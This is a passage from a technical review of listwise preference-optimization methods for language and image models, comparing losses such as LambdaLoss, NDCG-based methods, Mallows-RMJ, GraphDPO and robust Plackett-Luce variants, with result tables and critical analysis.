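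Every loss used all eight responses, and the pairwise losses used all the pairs, so differences in the results can't come from some methods seeing more responses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of two judges preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's reference answer. One judge was the labelling model and the other was PaLM 2, a separate Google model. The first two losses fit each score to its label without comparing responses.

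| Loss | Summaries: labelling model | Summaries: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: labelling model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Cross-entropy per response | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| All-pairs logistic | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Full ranking | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
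| LambdaLoss | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The full-ranking likelihood did no better than the all-pairs loss on either dataset, which is unsurprising because its theoretical advantage is small for lists of this length. LambdaLoss performed best in every column.

The labelling model's scores as a judge deserve little weight, because the team also used it to label the training data and to pick the best checkpoint of each run. On dialogue, it preferred the LambdaLoss policy to the reference answer 93% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 48% of the time. A gap this wide suggests that the policies learned to score well with the model that labelled their data.

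When PaLM 2 judged the outputs, LambdaLoss beat the all-pairs loss by 3.1 percentage points on dialogue, clearly more than the uncertainty of about one point in each figure. Its 1.2-point lead on summaries was within the error. When the team trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, LambdaLoss led by 1.4 points on summaries, slightly more than the combined uncertainty, and by 1.0 point on dialogue, which was slightly below it.

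Human ratings showed a similar pattern. For each case, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the outputs of three of the small policies and picked the best. On summaries they chose LambdaLoss 40% of the time, the all-pairs loss 19% and the full-ranking likelihood 16%, with the remainder counted as ties. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. With the larger policy, LambdaLoss had only a slight lead on summaries, with 27% against 25% for the all-pairs loss. A loss that helps a small model may help a stronger one much less.

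These experiments all used labels from a model. The team also ran a test with human rankings from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations whose responses volunteers had ranked, using only prompts with exactly three ranked responses. PaLM 2 preferred LambdaLoss's output to the reference answer 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for all pairs and 23.5% for the full ranking. But the test set had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss's lead over all pairs amounts to two or three of them. The test also doesn't test the main argument for LambdaLoss, because only the order of the responses is known. Every list of three gets the same labels, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the loss treats clear differences and near-ties alike and can only give more weight to pairs that involve the top of the list.

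The team tested which parts of the weight mattered by holding either the label factor or the position factor constant. The full weight worked best on both larger datasets. Setting all the weights equal reduces the loss to the all-pairs loss.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt on the summaries. Most losses performed better with lists of more than two responses, but only LambdaLoss kept improving as the lists grew. These gains are per prompt. A list of eight requires four times as many sampled responses as a pair and 28 labelled comparisons instead of one, so the gain per response or per label is much smaller. They acknowledge that longer lists need more labelling and suggest reconstructing the labels from only some of the comparisons.

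### Optimizing a ranking metric directly

LambdaLoss is connected to discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality. Each item contributes (2^ψ − 1) / log2(1 + rank) to the total, so a good item counts for more near the top. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives normalised DCG (NDCG), which equals 1 when the order is perfect.

Suppose the four radiator responses A, B, C and D have labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Swapping the top two reduces NDCG from 1 to 0.91, while swapping the bottom two reduces it only to 0.99, even though D is dangerous and C is merely incomplete. Giving more weight to the top of the list makes sense for a search engine, because people mostly read the first few results. It is less obviously right for a language model, because keeping the worst response at the bottom may matter as much for safety as getting the best one to the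 top.

NDCG is awkward to train on because it changes only when two responses swap places, so small changes in the scores usually give the training algorithm no gradient to use. Two recent methods solve this by replacing the sort with a smooth approximation.

#### Permutative Preference Alignment

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, use a table of probabilities instead of a definite order. Each row is a rank and each column is a response, so an entry might be the probability that response B is in second place. The method fills the table from the policy's current scores, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to about 1. It uses these probabilities to average the gains at each rank, applies the usual discounts and maximises the result.

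The method builds on the same implicit scores as DPO. The team trained on about 60,000 prompts with eight responses each, drawn from an existing dataset and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels. The main baselines used the same eight responses, except ordinary DPO, which used only the best and worst.

The table shows Mistral-7B's win rates, in percent, against the model before preference training. The preference model is a separate model that compares two responses, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval. The average combines these two measures with ArmoRM's scores and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

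| Method | Responses used | Preference model | AlpacaEval | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 8 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Hinge | 8 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| Full ranking | 8 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| LambdaLoss | 8 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| Permutative Preference Alignment | 8 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 80.9 |

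The largest difference in the table comes from the number of responses. Going from two responses to eight raised DPO's average by at least 11 points, while the six methods that used eight responses were within 3 points of one another. Comparing the best response with each of the other seven worked about as well as using all 28 pairs, which fits the earlier calculation that a ranking of eight is equivalent to only about 10.6 independent comparisons. But training on eight responses took about 12 hours, compared with three and a half for two.

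Permutative Preference Alignment had the highest average, but only 0.1 points above LambdaLoss. All-pairs DPO scored slightly higher than the new method on the preference model, and RankNet, another pairwise logistic baseline, scored higher on both the preference model and ArmoRM. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored 1.7 points higher than all-pairs DPO on AlpacaEval but 1.5 points lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. On the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, its average was 60.2, compared with 58.7 for all-pairs DPO and 59.7 for the hinge loss.

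Human raters also compared the methods on 300 pairs of outputs. They preferred Permutative Preference Alignment to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO 54% of the time. With about 100 pairs for each comparison, neither result is distinguishable from an even split.

On Qwen2-0.5B, increasing the list from two responses to four raised all-pairs DPO's win rate, measured with the preference model, from 60.8% to 63.3%, but increasing it to eight raised the rate only to 63.8%. The new method improved more steadily, from 61.9% with two responses to 62.9% with four and 64.3% with eight.

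Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO can reach a low loss on a list while still ranking it wrongly. In their example, the scores from the best response to the worst are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The average loss over the three pairs is 0.662, below the 0.693 of a policy that scores all the responses equally, even though the last two are in the wrong order. The example is correct but shows little about where training leads. A wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss over the pairs, so a total below 0.693 guarantees the right order. Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that training on NDCG corrects more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO, but it assumes that NDCG training changes scores in the right direction more reliably, which is most of what needs proving.

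The paper's own experiments raise a further doubt about why the method works. A setting called the temperature controls how closely the smooth version follows the true NDCG, and the policy tended to get worse as the match improved. Replacing 2^ψ − 1 with the plain label made little difference. The benefit may therefore come from using a smooth loss over the whole list rather than from NDCG in particular.

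#### Direct Ranking Preference Optimization

*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024), later retitled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, approximates the sort differently. Its method, direct ranking preference optimization (DRPO), compares neighbouring responses in several rounds, as a simple sorting procedure would. It swaps each pair partially, to a degree that depends on the difference between their scores, rather than fully or not at all. Each row and each column of the resulting table automatically adds up to 1.

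DRPO also replaces the implicit score with

s(y) = log π(y) / length(y) + τ · rank(y) − β · V.

Here the rank comes from the labels, starting at 0 for the best response. V is a running average of past log-probabilities per token at that rank. The rank term favours worse responses, so a better response has to beat a worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between them in the list. Dividing by length reduces the bias towards short responses. The reference model no longer appears in the score, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the policy near its starting point.

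The main experiments used Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with six newly sampled responses added to the original two for each prompt. The policies were Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DRPO's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 42.8% of the time for the smaller model and 69.1% for the larger. All-pairs DPO on the same lists reached 33.9% and 56.2%, LiPO-λ reached 35.6% and 63.0%, and DPO on single pairs reached 28.3% and 47.6%. Most of these figures have uncertainties of 2 to 5 percentage points.

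DRPO changes both the loss and the score, and an experiment on the smaller model separates their effects. With DPO's usual implicit score, the NDCG loss reached 38.3%, so about half of DRPO's 8.9-point lead over all-pairs DPO came from the loss and half from the new score. With the same kind of score, the NDCG loss led LiPO-λ by 2.7 points, which is within the error. Adding the new score to PiRank, an older method that also smooths NDCG, raised it from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost level with DRPO. Zhou and colleagues did not report LambdaLoss with the new score, which would have been the most useful comparison.

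The same experiments show that methods with the same likelihood can perform very differently. On the smaller model, listwise DPO reached 35.7% and PRO reached 28.4%. Zhao and colleagues note that the two methods compute a response's score differently, although LiPO treats them as equivalent.

On Mistral-7B, trained with four responses per prompt, DRPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. This comparison had no all-pairs baseline, so DRPO's lead over DPO may come mostly from the extra responses. In an experiment that included this baseline, using a model that accepts images as input, DRPO scored 56.2% on MM-Bench, a test of visual understanding, compared with 54.6% for LiPO-λ and 52.6% for all-pairs DPO.

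Zhou and colleagues justify using NDCG by showing that it rose together with the win rate during DRPO training. But two measures that both improve over a training run will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. NDCG is also computed on stored responses, which the trained policy may rarely generate, a weakness that Zhang and Ranganath identified in ranking accuracy.

### Ranked lists of images

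Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, so DPO's implicit score is unavailable. As a substitute, researchers add noise to the image and measure how much better the policy predicts that noise than the reference model does.

In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the full-ranking likelihood to diffusion models. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, combines users' feedback on images for the same caption into a ranked list, then trains the policy to prefer each image to all those below it. Unlike the two previous methods, it uses the Plackett-Luce model and no ranking metric. They report that it consistently beat pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with preferences across image generation, image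 editing and adaptation to individual users.

This differs from the results for text, where the full-ranking likelihood was no better than all-pairs DPO. How the lists are built could explain part of the gain. If users preferred image 1 to image 2 and image 2 to image 3, the combined list also ranks image 1 above image 3, a comparison that the original feedback may not contain. The fair baseline is therefore DPO trained on every pair that the list implies.

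*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether a policy for generating images needs the whole order. The team combined pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, into lists and scored every image with a reward model. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, sets a target for each image's implicit score. The target is positive if the image's share of the list's reward is above average and negative if it is below. Most of the pairwise baselines in the main comparison were published models that the team had not retrained on these lists, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

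Their ablation is more informative, because it kept the training setup the same and changed only the reward information used. ImageReward, a separate model that scores images, gave the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model an average of 0.17. Training with the full reward scores raised this to 0.81. Training with only the identity of the best image raised it to 0.78, about 95% of the improvement from full scores. Training with only the order, converted into equally spaced rewards, raised it to just 0.58. The order includes the identity of the best image, so a lack of information can't explain why it did worse than the best image alone. The likely cause is the equal spacing, which changes how strongly the loss favours the best image over the others.

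## Partial rankings, ties and mistaken orderings

A labeller who reads the four radiator responses may be sure that A is the best and D the worst, but have no firm view about B and C. If the labeller must give a full ranking, they have to guess which of the two is better, and training then treats the guess as a real preference. Developers can instead record only the best response, the best few, or an order with ties. How much useful information this loses depends on how informative the lower part of a ranking is and how often it is wrong.

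### How much of the order to record

A labeller could report any of these judgements about the radiator responses:

- Single best: A is the best of the four.
- Top-k: the best k responses, in order. With k = 2, A is first and B second, and C and D come below them in no particular order.
- Full ranking: A, B, C, D.
- Tie: B and C are equally good, so both come below A and above D.
- Incomparable: B is too long and C leaves out a step, and the labeller can't say which fault is worse.

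Ties and incomparable responses look alike in the data because neither response wins, but they mean different things. If responses B and C are exactly tied, fixing a typo in C should make C better. If they are incomparable, the labeller will probably still be unable to choose after the fix.

Under Plackett-Luce with equal scores, picking the best of m remaining responses gives as much Fisher information as 2(1 − 1/m) pairwise comparisons. With four responses, the first choice is equivalent to 1.5 comparisons, the second to 1.33 and the third to 1, which add up to the 3.8 calculated earlier for the full ranking. Recording only the best response therefore keeps 39% of the information, and recording the top two keeps 74%. With five responses, recording the top two keeps 57%.

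This calculation assumes that labellers make the last choice as reliably as the first. If they find mediocre responses harder to tell apart, the bottom of the ranking is less informative. That part of the ranking may also matter less, since a well-trained policy should rarely produce such responses.

### Two models of partial rankings

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO to partial rankings with Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). RCPO starts with a formula for the probability that someone picks a particular top-k list from a set of responses. It then puts DPO's implicit scores into the formula and trains the policy to make the recorded choices more probable. Tang and Feng test two such formulas.

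The multinomial logit model uses only the first k factors of the Plackett-Luce formula. If a labeller is given four responses, A to D, and ranks A first and B second, the loss compares A with the other three and B with C and D, but does not compare C with D. With only two responses, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The Mallows-RMJ model uses only the order of the responses. It assumes that there is one central ranking and that people's choices scatter around it. (RMJ stands for reverse major index, the measure of distance between rankings that the model uses.) The probability that someone picks a response y as the best of a set of n is

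P(y is picked) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where d is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking puts above y, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when choices are more scattered. With φ = 0.5 and the central ranking A, B, C, D, people pick A 53% of the time, B 27%, C 13% and D 7%. With only two responses, they pick the better one 67% of the time, whichever two they are. This is implausible for the radiator example, because people should reject the dangerous D far more reliably than the overlong B. The advantage is that the model can't be misled by wrong estimates of how large the differences are.

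Taken literally, the Mallows-RMJ likelihood only counts responses in the wrong order, which gives the training algorithm no gradient. Tang and Feng therefore replace each count with a smooth curve. If a labeller puts A first and B second among the four responses, the loss is

−log φ · [3σ(s_B − s_A) + σ(s_C − s_B) + σ(s_D − s_B)],

where s is the implicit score. The smoothing brings score gaps back in, but they are gaps in the policy's own scores, and the labels still supply only an order.

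The smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss differs most from DPO on pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. DPO gives a pair a weight of σ(−gap), where the gap is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The Mallows-RMJ loss uses σ(gap) · σ(−gap). At a gap of 3, where the policy agrees with the label, both weights are about 0.05. At a gap of −3, DPO's weight is about 0.95, while the Mallows-RMJ weight is still about 0.05. The Mallows-RMJ loss therefore gives the most weight to close calls and little to strong disagreements, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also makes the policy's large errors harder to correct.

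Tang and Feng estimate φ for each prompt from the model's uncertainty about each next token, so prompts with lower uncertainty get more weight. This is a rough proxy, since this uncertainty can be low even when labellers disagree about the question.

### Longer rankings and longer answers

In the main experiment, Tang and Feng sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with a reward model. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained policies against the benchmarks' baseline models. SimPO, in the second row, is a variant of DPO that scores responses by their average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. All figures are win rates in percent.

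| Loss | Labels | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | Best against worst | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top 2 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Multinomial logit | Best of 5 | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Multinomial logit | Top 2 of 5 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
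| Mallows-RMJ | Best of 5 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top 2 of 5 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top 3 of 5 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top 4 of 5 | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Among the Mallows-RMJ runs, ranking only the top two responses scored best on AlpacaEval. Ranking the top four amounts to a full ranking, since only one response is left. It scored about 2 points lower on both AlpacaEval measures, although the raw difference is within the error. On Arena-Hard, the three ranking lengths scored within half a point of each other. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to judge and that long rankings burden annotators. In this experiment a reward model scored each response separately, so only the first explanation can apply.

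The top-two Mallows-RMJ policy had a raw win rate 12.8 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 0.7 points higher, so most of the raw gain probably reflects longer responses. SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all. Tang and Feng report a 4.0-point lead on this measure over the strongest baseline outside their framework, but that comparison excludes DPO and SimPO, which they count as special cases of the framework.

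Much of the raw gain also came from changing the loss rather than from ranking. Trained on the same best-and-worst pairs as DPO, the Mallows-RMJ policy already reached 48.7%, about two-thirds of the way from DPO's score to 53.0%. Keeping the loss fixed gives a fairer test of richer labels. Moving from pairs to the top two of five raised the Mallows-RMJ policy's length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points, which is some evidence that the extra ranking information helps. But the best of five gave no improvement over pairs on this measure, and the multinomial logit policy did slightly worse with the top two than with the single best.

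The results also vary with the judge and the starting model. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9% and the top-two Mallows-RMJ policy scored 25.8%. The new method's length-controlled win rate was 2.4 points below DPO's with Gemma-2-9B as the starting model and 6.3 points above it with Mistral-7B.

Tang and Feng also found that the top-two method needed roughly 40% of the data to match fully trained DPO. This saves prompts but not much computation. A full run of the top-two method took 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO, so training on 40% of the data would take about 1.4 hours.

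### Why more pairs made DPO worse

Training DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two reduced its length-controlled win rate from 41.2% to 33.0%. This is surprising because all-pairs DPO improved with longer lists in LiPO's experiments and clearly beat best-against-worst DPO in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Bad labels can't easily explain the difference, because the multinomial logit loss reached 40.1% using the same top-two rankings.

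A more likely cause is how the pairs were used in training. Ranking the top two of five responses gives seven pairs, of which the best response wins four and the second-best wins three. Training on these pairs took 11.5 hours, between seven and eight times as long as training on one pair per prompt, which suggests that each pair was a separate training example. Each pass through the data would then have included the best response four times and updated the policy about seven times as often. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in the same way until OpenAI grouped the pairs by prompt. LiPO also computes its loss over a whole list.

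The choice of pairs may also contribute. The best and worst of five responses usually differ clearly, while the best and second-best may be nearly the same. A direct test would train DPO on the same seven pairs twice, once as separate examples and once grouped by prompt, with the same number of updates. Until someone runs this test, the result is better read as a warning about implementation than as evidence against using all the pairs.

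### Ties as layers

Automatic checks produce many ties. If a test marks answers to a maths problem as right or wrong, eight answers fall into at most two groups, and any order within a group is arbitrary. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, handle this with a method called GraphDPO. (They are a different team from LiPO's.) GraphDPO puts tied responses in the same layer and compares each response only with those in strictly worse layers. For response i, the loss is

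loss_i = −s_i + log(exp(s_i) + sum over responses j in worse layers of exp(s_j)),

and the total is the average over all responses that have a layer below them. With two responses and a clear winner, this is DPO.

Suppose we check only whether the radiator instructions are complete and safe. A and B pass, C and D fail, and all the implicit scores start at 0. The losses for A and B are both log 3 = 1.10, because each is compared with C and D but not with the other. The gradient of the average loss pushes A and B up by 1/3 each and C and D down by 1/3 each.

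A full-ranking loss needs a complete order, so someone has to break the ties, for example as A, B, C, D. The pushes are then 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. D falls far more than C, and A rises more than B, although each pair tied on the check. Breaking the ties at random each time would make these differences average out, but they would still add noise to each update.

The pushes change as the policy learns. If the scores reach 1 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D, the loss is 0.41 for A and 0.86 for B. B, the correct response with the lower score, now gets a larger push upwards than A, and C, the wrong response with the higher score, gets a larger push downwards than D.

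GraphDPO's loss only approximates a ranking model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. With equal scores, Plackett-Luce gives a probability of 1/6 that A and B take the top two places. Multiplying the probabilities behind GraphDPO's two terms gives 1/9, because the product treats two overlapping comparisons as independent.

Layers can represent some incomparable responses but not all. If B and C are incomparable and both are ranked between A and D, they can share a layer. But if a labeller prefers C to D and can't compare B with either, B would have to share a layer with both, which is impossible because C and D are in different layers. GraphDPO's formula also works for a more general graph that records only the comparisons someone made, but all the experiments used layers.

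#### Results on mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, sampling eight responses per prompt from the current policy. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH-500 contains competition problems, with answers to both marked right or wrong. APPS contains programming problems, and responses are layered by the share of tests each program passes. SWEPO is a DPO variant that contrasts weighted groups of good and bad responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, and for APPS the share of tests passed.

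| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO (full ranking) | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with anchoring | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO scored highest on all three benchmarks, by margins larger than the variation between training runs. The gains on MATH-500 should be interpreted with some caution because the starting score was very low. The starting model was built to reason at length, but training limited its responses to 2,000 tokens, so every method may have improved the score partly by teaching the model to finish sooner.

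A comparison with only two responses per prompt helps show where GraphDPO's advantage comes from. In this setting, GraphDPO and PRO have the same loss whenever one response is right and the other wrong, so they differ only in how they handle ties. GraphDPO still scored 88.8%, compared with 86.7% for PRO. Ties must have been very common, because two answers from a model that is right 81% of the time would tie in 69% of cases if every problem were equally hard, and more often if difficulty varied. Each method was trained only once, but the result suggests that ordering ties arbitrarily hurts performance.

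In theory, ties can't explain the lead over LiPO, because LambdaLoss, the loss that LiPO recommends, gives a pair zero weight when the two labels are equal and so should ignore ties as well. This lead must come from something else, such as comparing each response with all the worse ones jointly, or from how the team implemented the baseline.

Liu and colleagues argue from their APPS results that having more layers helps. GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points on problems they label as having two layers, 25.9 points on those with three, and 36.2 points on those with four or more. The group with four or more has only 13 problems. The two-layer group has 329 of the 400, but fewer than half of the problems had two or more layers, so this group must include many where all eight programs tied. Problems on which programs pass some of the tests may also simply be easier to improve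 on. Measuring GraphDPO's lead over LiPO in each group would be more convincing.

#### Anchoring to a correct solution

If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, they form a single layer, so the loss is zero, just as a GRPO group gives no training signal when every response fails. Ground-truth anchoring adds a verified solution and trains the policy to prefer it to every worse response. In the GSM8K runs, the weight on this term fell from 2.5 to 1 during training.

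Anchoring added 3.0 points on GSM8K with two responses per prompt, but only 0.3 with eight. With eight responses, it added 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 0.8 on APPS. Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct response already, so the verified solution adds less. Sampling more responses also had diminishing returns. Without anchoring, GSM8K accuracy rose from 88.8% with two responses to 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight.

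Adding the same solutions to PRO's lists didn't improve its accuracy, which went from 88.7% to 88.3%. GraphDPO's lead therefore doesn't depend on access to the solutions.

### Several qualities at once

People often find responses incomparable because they care about more than one quality. B explains the procedure better than C, but C obeys the step limit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, keep the judgements about each quality separate until training. Their method, λ-DPO, starts with a set of shares for each quality, which say how much of the preference each response should get. It mixes these with weights λ that add up to 1:

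target(y) = λ_1 · p_1(y) + … + λ_m · p_m(y).

It then trains the policy to match these targets with the softmax loss described earlier.

Suppose the shares for correctness are 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, and the shares for obeying the step limit are 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30. With equal weights, the targets are 0.35, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.175, so B comes second. If the step limit gets a weight of 0.8, the targets become 0.32, 0.16, 0.27 and 0.25, and B comes last. These targets are soft, so the policy should not prefer A without limit.

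The softmax loss did badly in LiPO's experiments. Sun and colleagues report better results with λ-DPO, but their benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning through multiple-choice questions, and no judge compared written responses. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt on four qualities. λ-DPO averaged 46.2% across six benchmarks with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 43.7% for DPO. The figures were 63.3% and 58.4% with Llama 3 8B, and 61.5% and 60.5% with Qwen2 7B.

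Mixing the qualities accounts for only a small part of the gain over DPO. The 1B model averaged between 45.5% and 45.8% when trained on any single quality. The equal mixture did better than the single qualities on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on WSC273, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, where its lead of 4 to 5 points amounts to about a dozen questions. It scored more than 3 points lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

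Sun and colleagues also state that users can change the weights after training to get different behaviour from the same model. The published equations don't support this, because the policy never receives the weights as an input. If training draws the weights at random, the loss averages over them, and the policy learns the same compromise as it would if the weights were fixed at their average. To let users choose, the policy would need to take the weights as input along with the prompt.

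### Cycles in AI judges' preferences

The methods above assume that the recorded order is at least consistent, but an AI judge that compares responses two at a time may not produce a consistent order. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several AI models judge every pair in sets of four responses and counted how many sets contained a cycle. Cycles appeared in 5% to 9% of sets, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although another passage of the paper gives a maximum of 6.7%. Random judgements would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets, so the judges were far more consistent than chance.

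A judge can make many errors but produce few cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge gets one of the six pairs wrong. If the wrong pair is B and C, the judgements fit the order A, C, B, D and contain no cycle. Only three of the six possible mistakes create a cycle, and these involve responses at least two places apart, which a judge is less likely to misorder. If all six pairs had the same small error rate, a cycle rate of 5% to 9% would imply that only 2% to 3% of judgements were wrong. The true rate is probably much higher, because errors concentrate on close pairs. Cycles also don't reveal consistent biases, since a judge that always prefers the longer response, for example, never produces one.

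Liu and colleagues use cycles to find and remove suspicious judgements during reinforcement learning. Their method looks for the order that contradicts the fewest judgements, deletes the judgements that conflict with it, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. With all the judgements counted, A and B tie at +1, and C and D tie at −1. Deleting the mistaken judgement gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the full order. The search is approximate, so it may sometimes delete the wrong judgement.

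The gains were modest. The team trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The trained model scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.0% for the best of the other reward methods and 49.1% for the starting model. With Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the corresponding scores were 52.5%, 51.9% and 49.2%. Both leads over the best alternative are within the margin of error. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the judge's mistakes don't produce cycles.

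### Training for mistaken orderings

A developer who can't find the mistakes can still choose a loss that is less sensitive to them. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that each recorded ranking is right with probability of at least 1 − ρ and could otherwise be any order at all. They then train the policy against the worst possibility:

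loss = (1 − ρ) · PL(recorded order) + ρ · PL(worst order),

where PL is the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss. The worst order turns out to be easy to find. It is the policy's own ranking turned upside down, with the lowest-scoring response first. Each step of the Plackett-Luce loss includes the log of a sum over the responses that remain, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first keeps all these sums as large as possible.

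In the earlier example, where A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse order has a loss of 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 · 0.72 + 0.05 · 3.72 = 0.87.

The correction mainly limits the policy's confidence. For two responses, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, whereas the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 is lowest at a gap of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% preference for the recorded winner, and rises after that. The correction does not discount labels that look wrong. If the policy's ranking is the exact opposite of the recorded one, the recorded order is the worst case, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss. The Mallows-RMJ loss, by contrast, gives such labels very little weight.

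Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt, and deliberately corrupted some of the training rankings in one of two ways: swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings, or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured how well each policy's implicit scores reproduced clean rankings of unseen responses using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

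| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the correction lowered the score by 0.015 on clean rankings and raised it by 0.008 when 40% of the rankings were corrupted in either way. The 0.008 gain means that 0.4% more of the pairs were in the right order, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was clear only when every training ranking had the wrong response in first place, and no policy performed very well in that condition. The results for Qwen3-0.6B were similar. With ρ = 0.10, the 8B model did worse than with the ordinary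 loss in every condition, so overestimating the noise can lower the score by more than a correct estimate would have raised it.

When every top response was wrong, using the whole ranking protected the policy more than the correction did. DPO fell to 0.039 because it learns from one chosen and one rejected response, and the chosen one was always wrong. A ranking of four responses still contains useful information after such an error, because moving even the last response to first place reverses only three of the six pairs. Two robust versions of DPO, designed for changes in which prompts or pairs appear in the data, did no better than ordinary DPO in this condition.

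Wu and colleagues also trained policies online, with a reward model ranking two or four new responses per prompt. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the policy's response, using the best tested value of ρ for each model (0.02 for the smaller and 0.05 for the larger).

| Model | 2 responses | 4 responses | 2 responses, robust | 4 responses, robust |
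|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.8 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.0 | 23.8 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Without the correction, training on four responses gave slightly worse results than training on two, even though four carry more information. Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes longer lists more reliable. But it also improved training on two responses by more than 2 points. With the correction, going from two responses to four added only 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The correction may help mainly by limiting confidence, which helps with pairs as well as lists.

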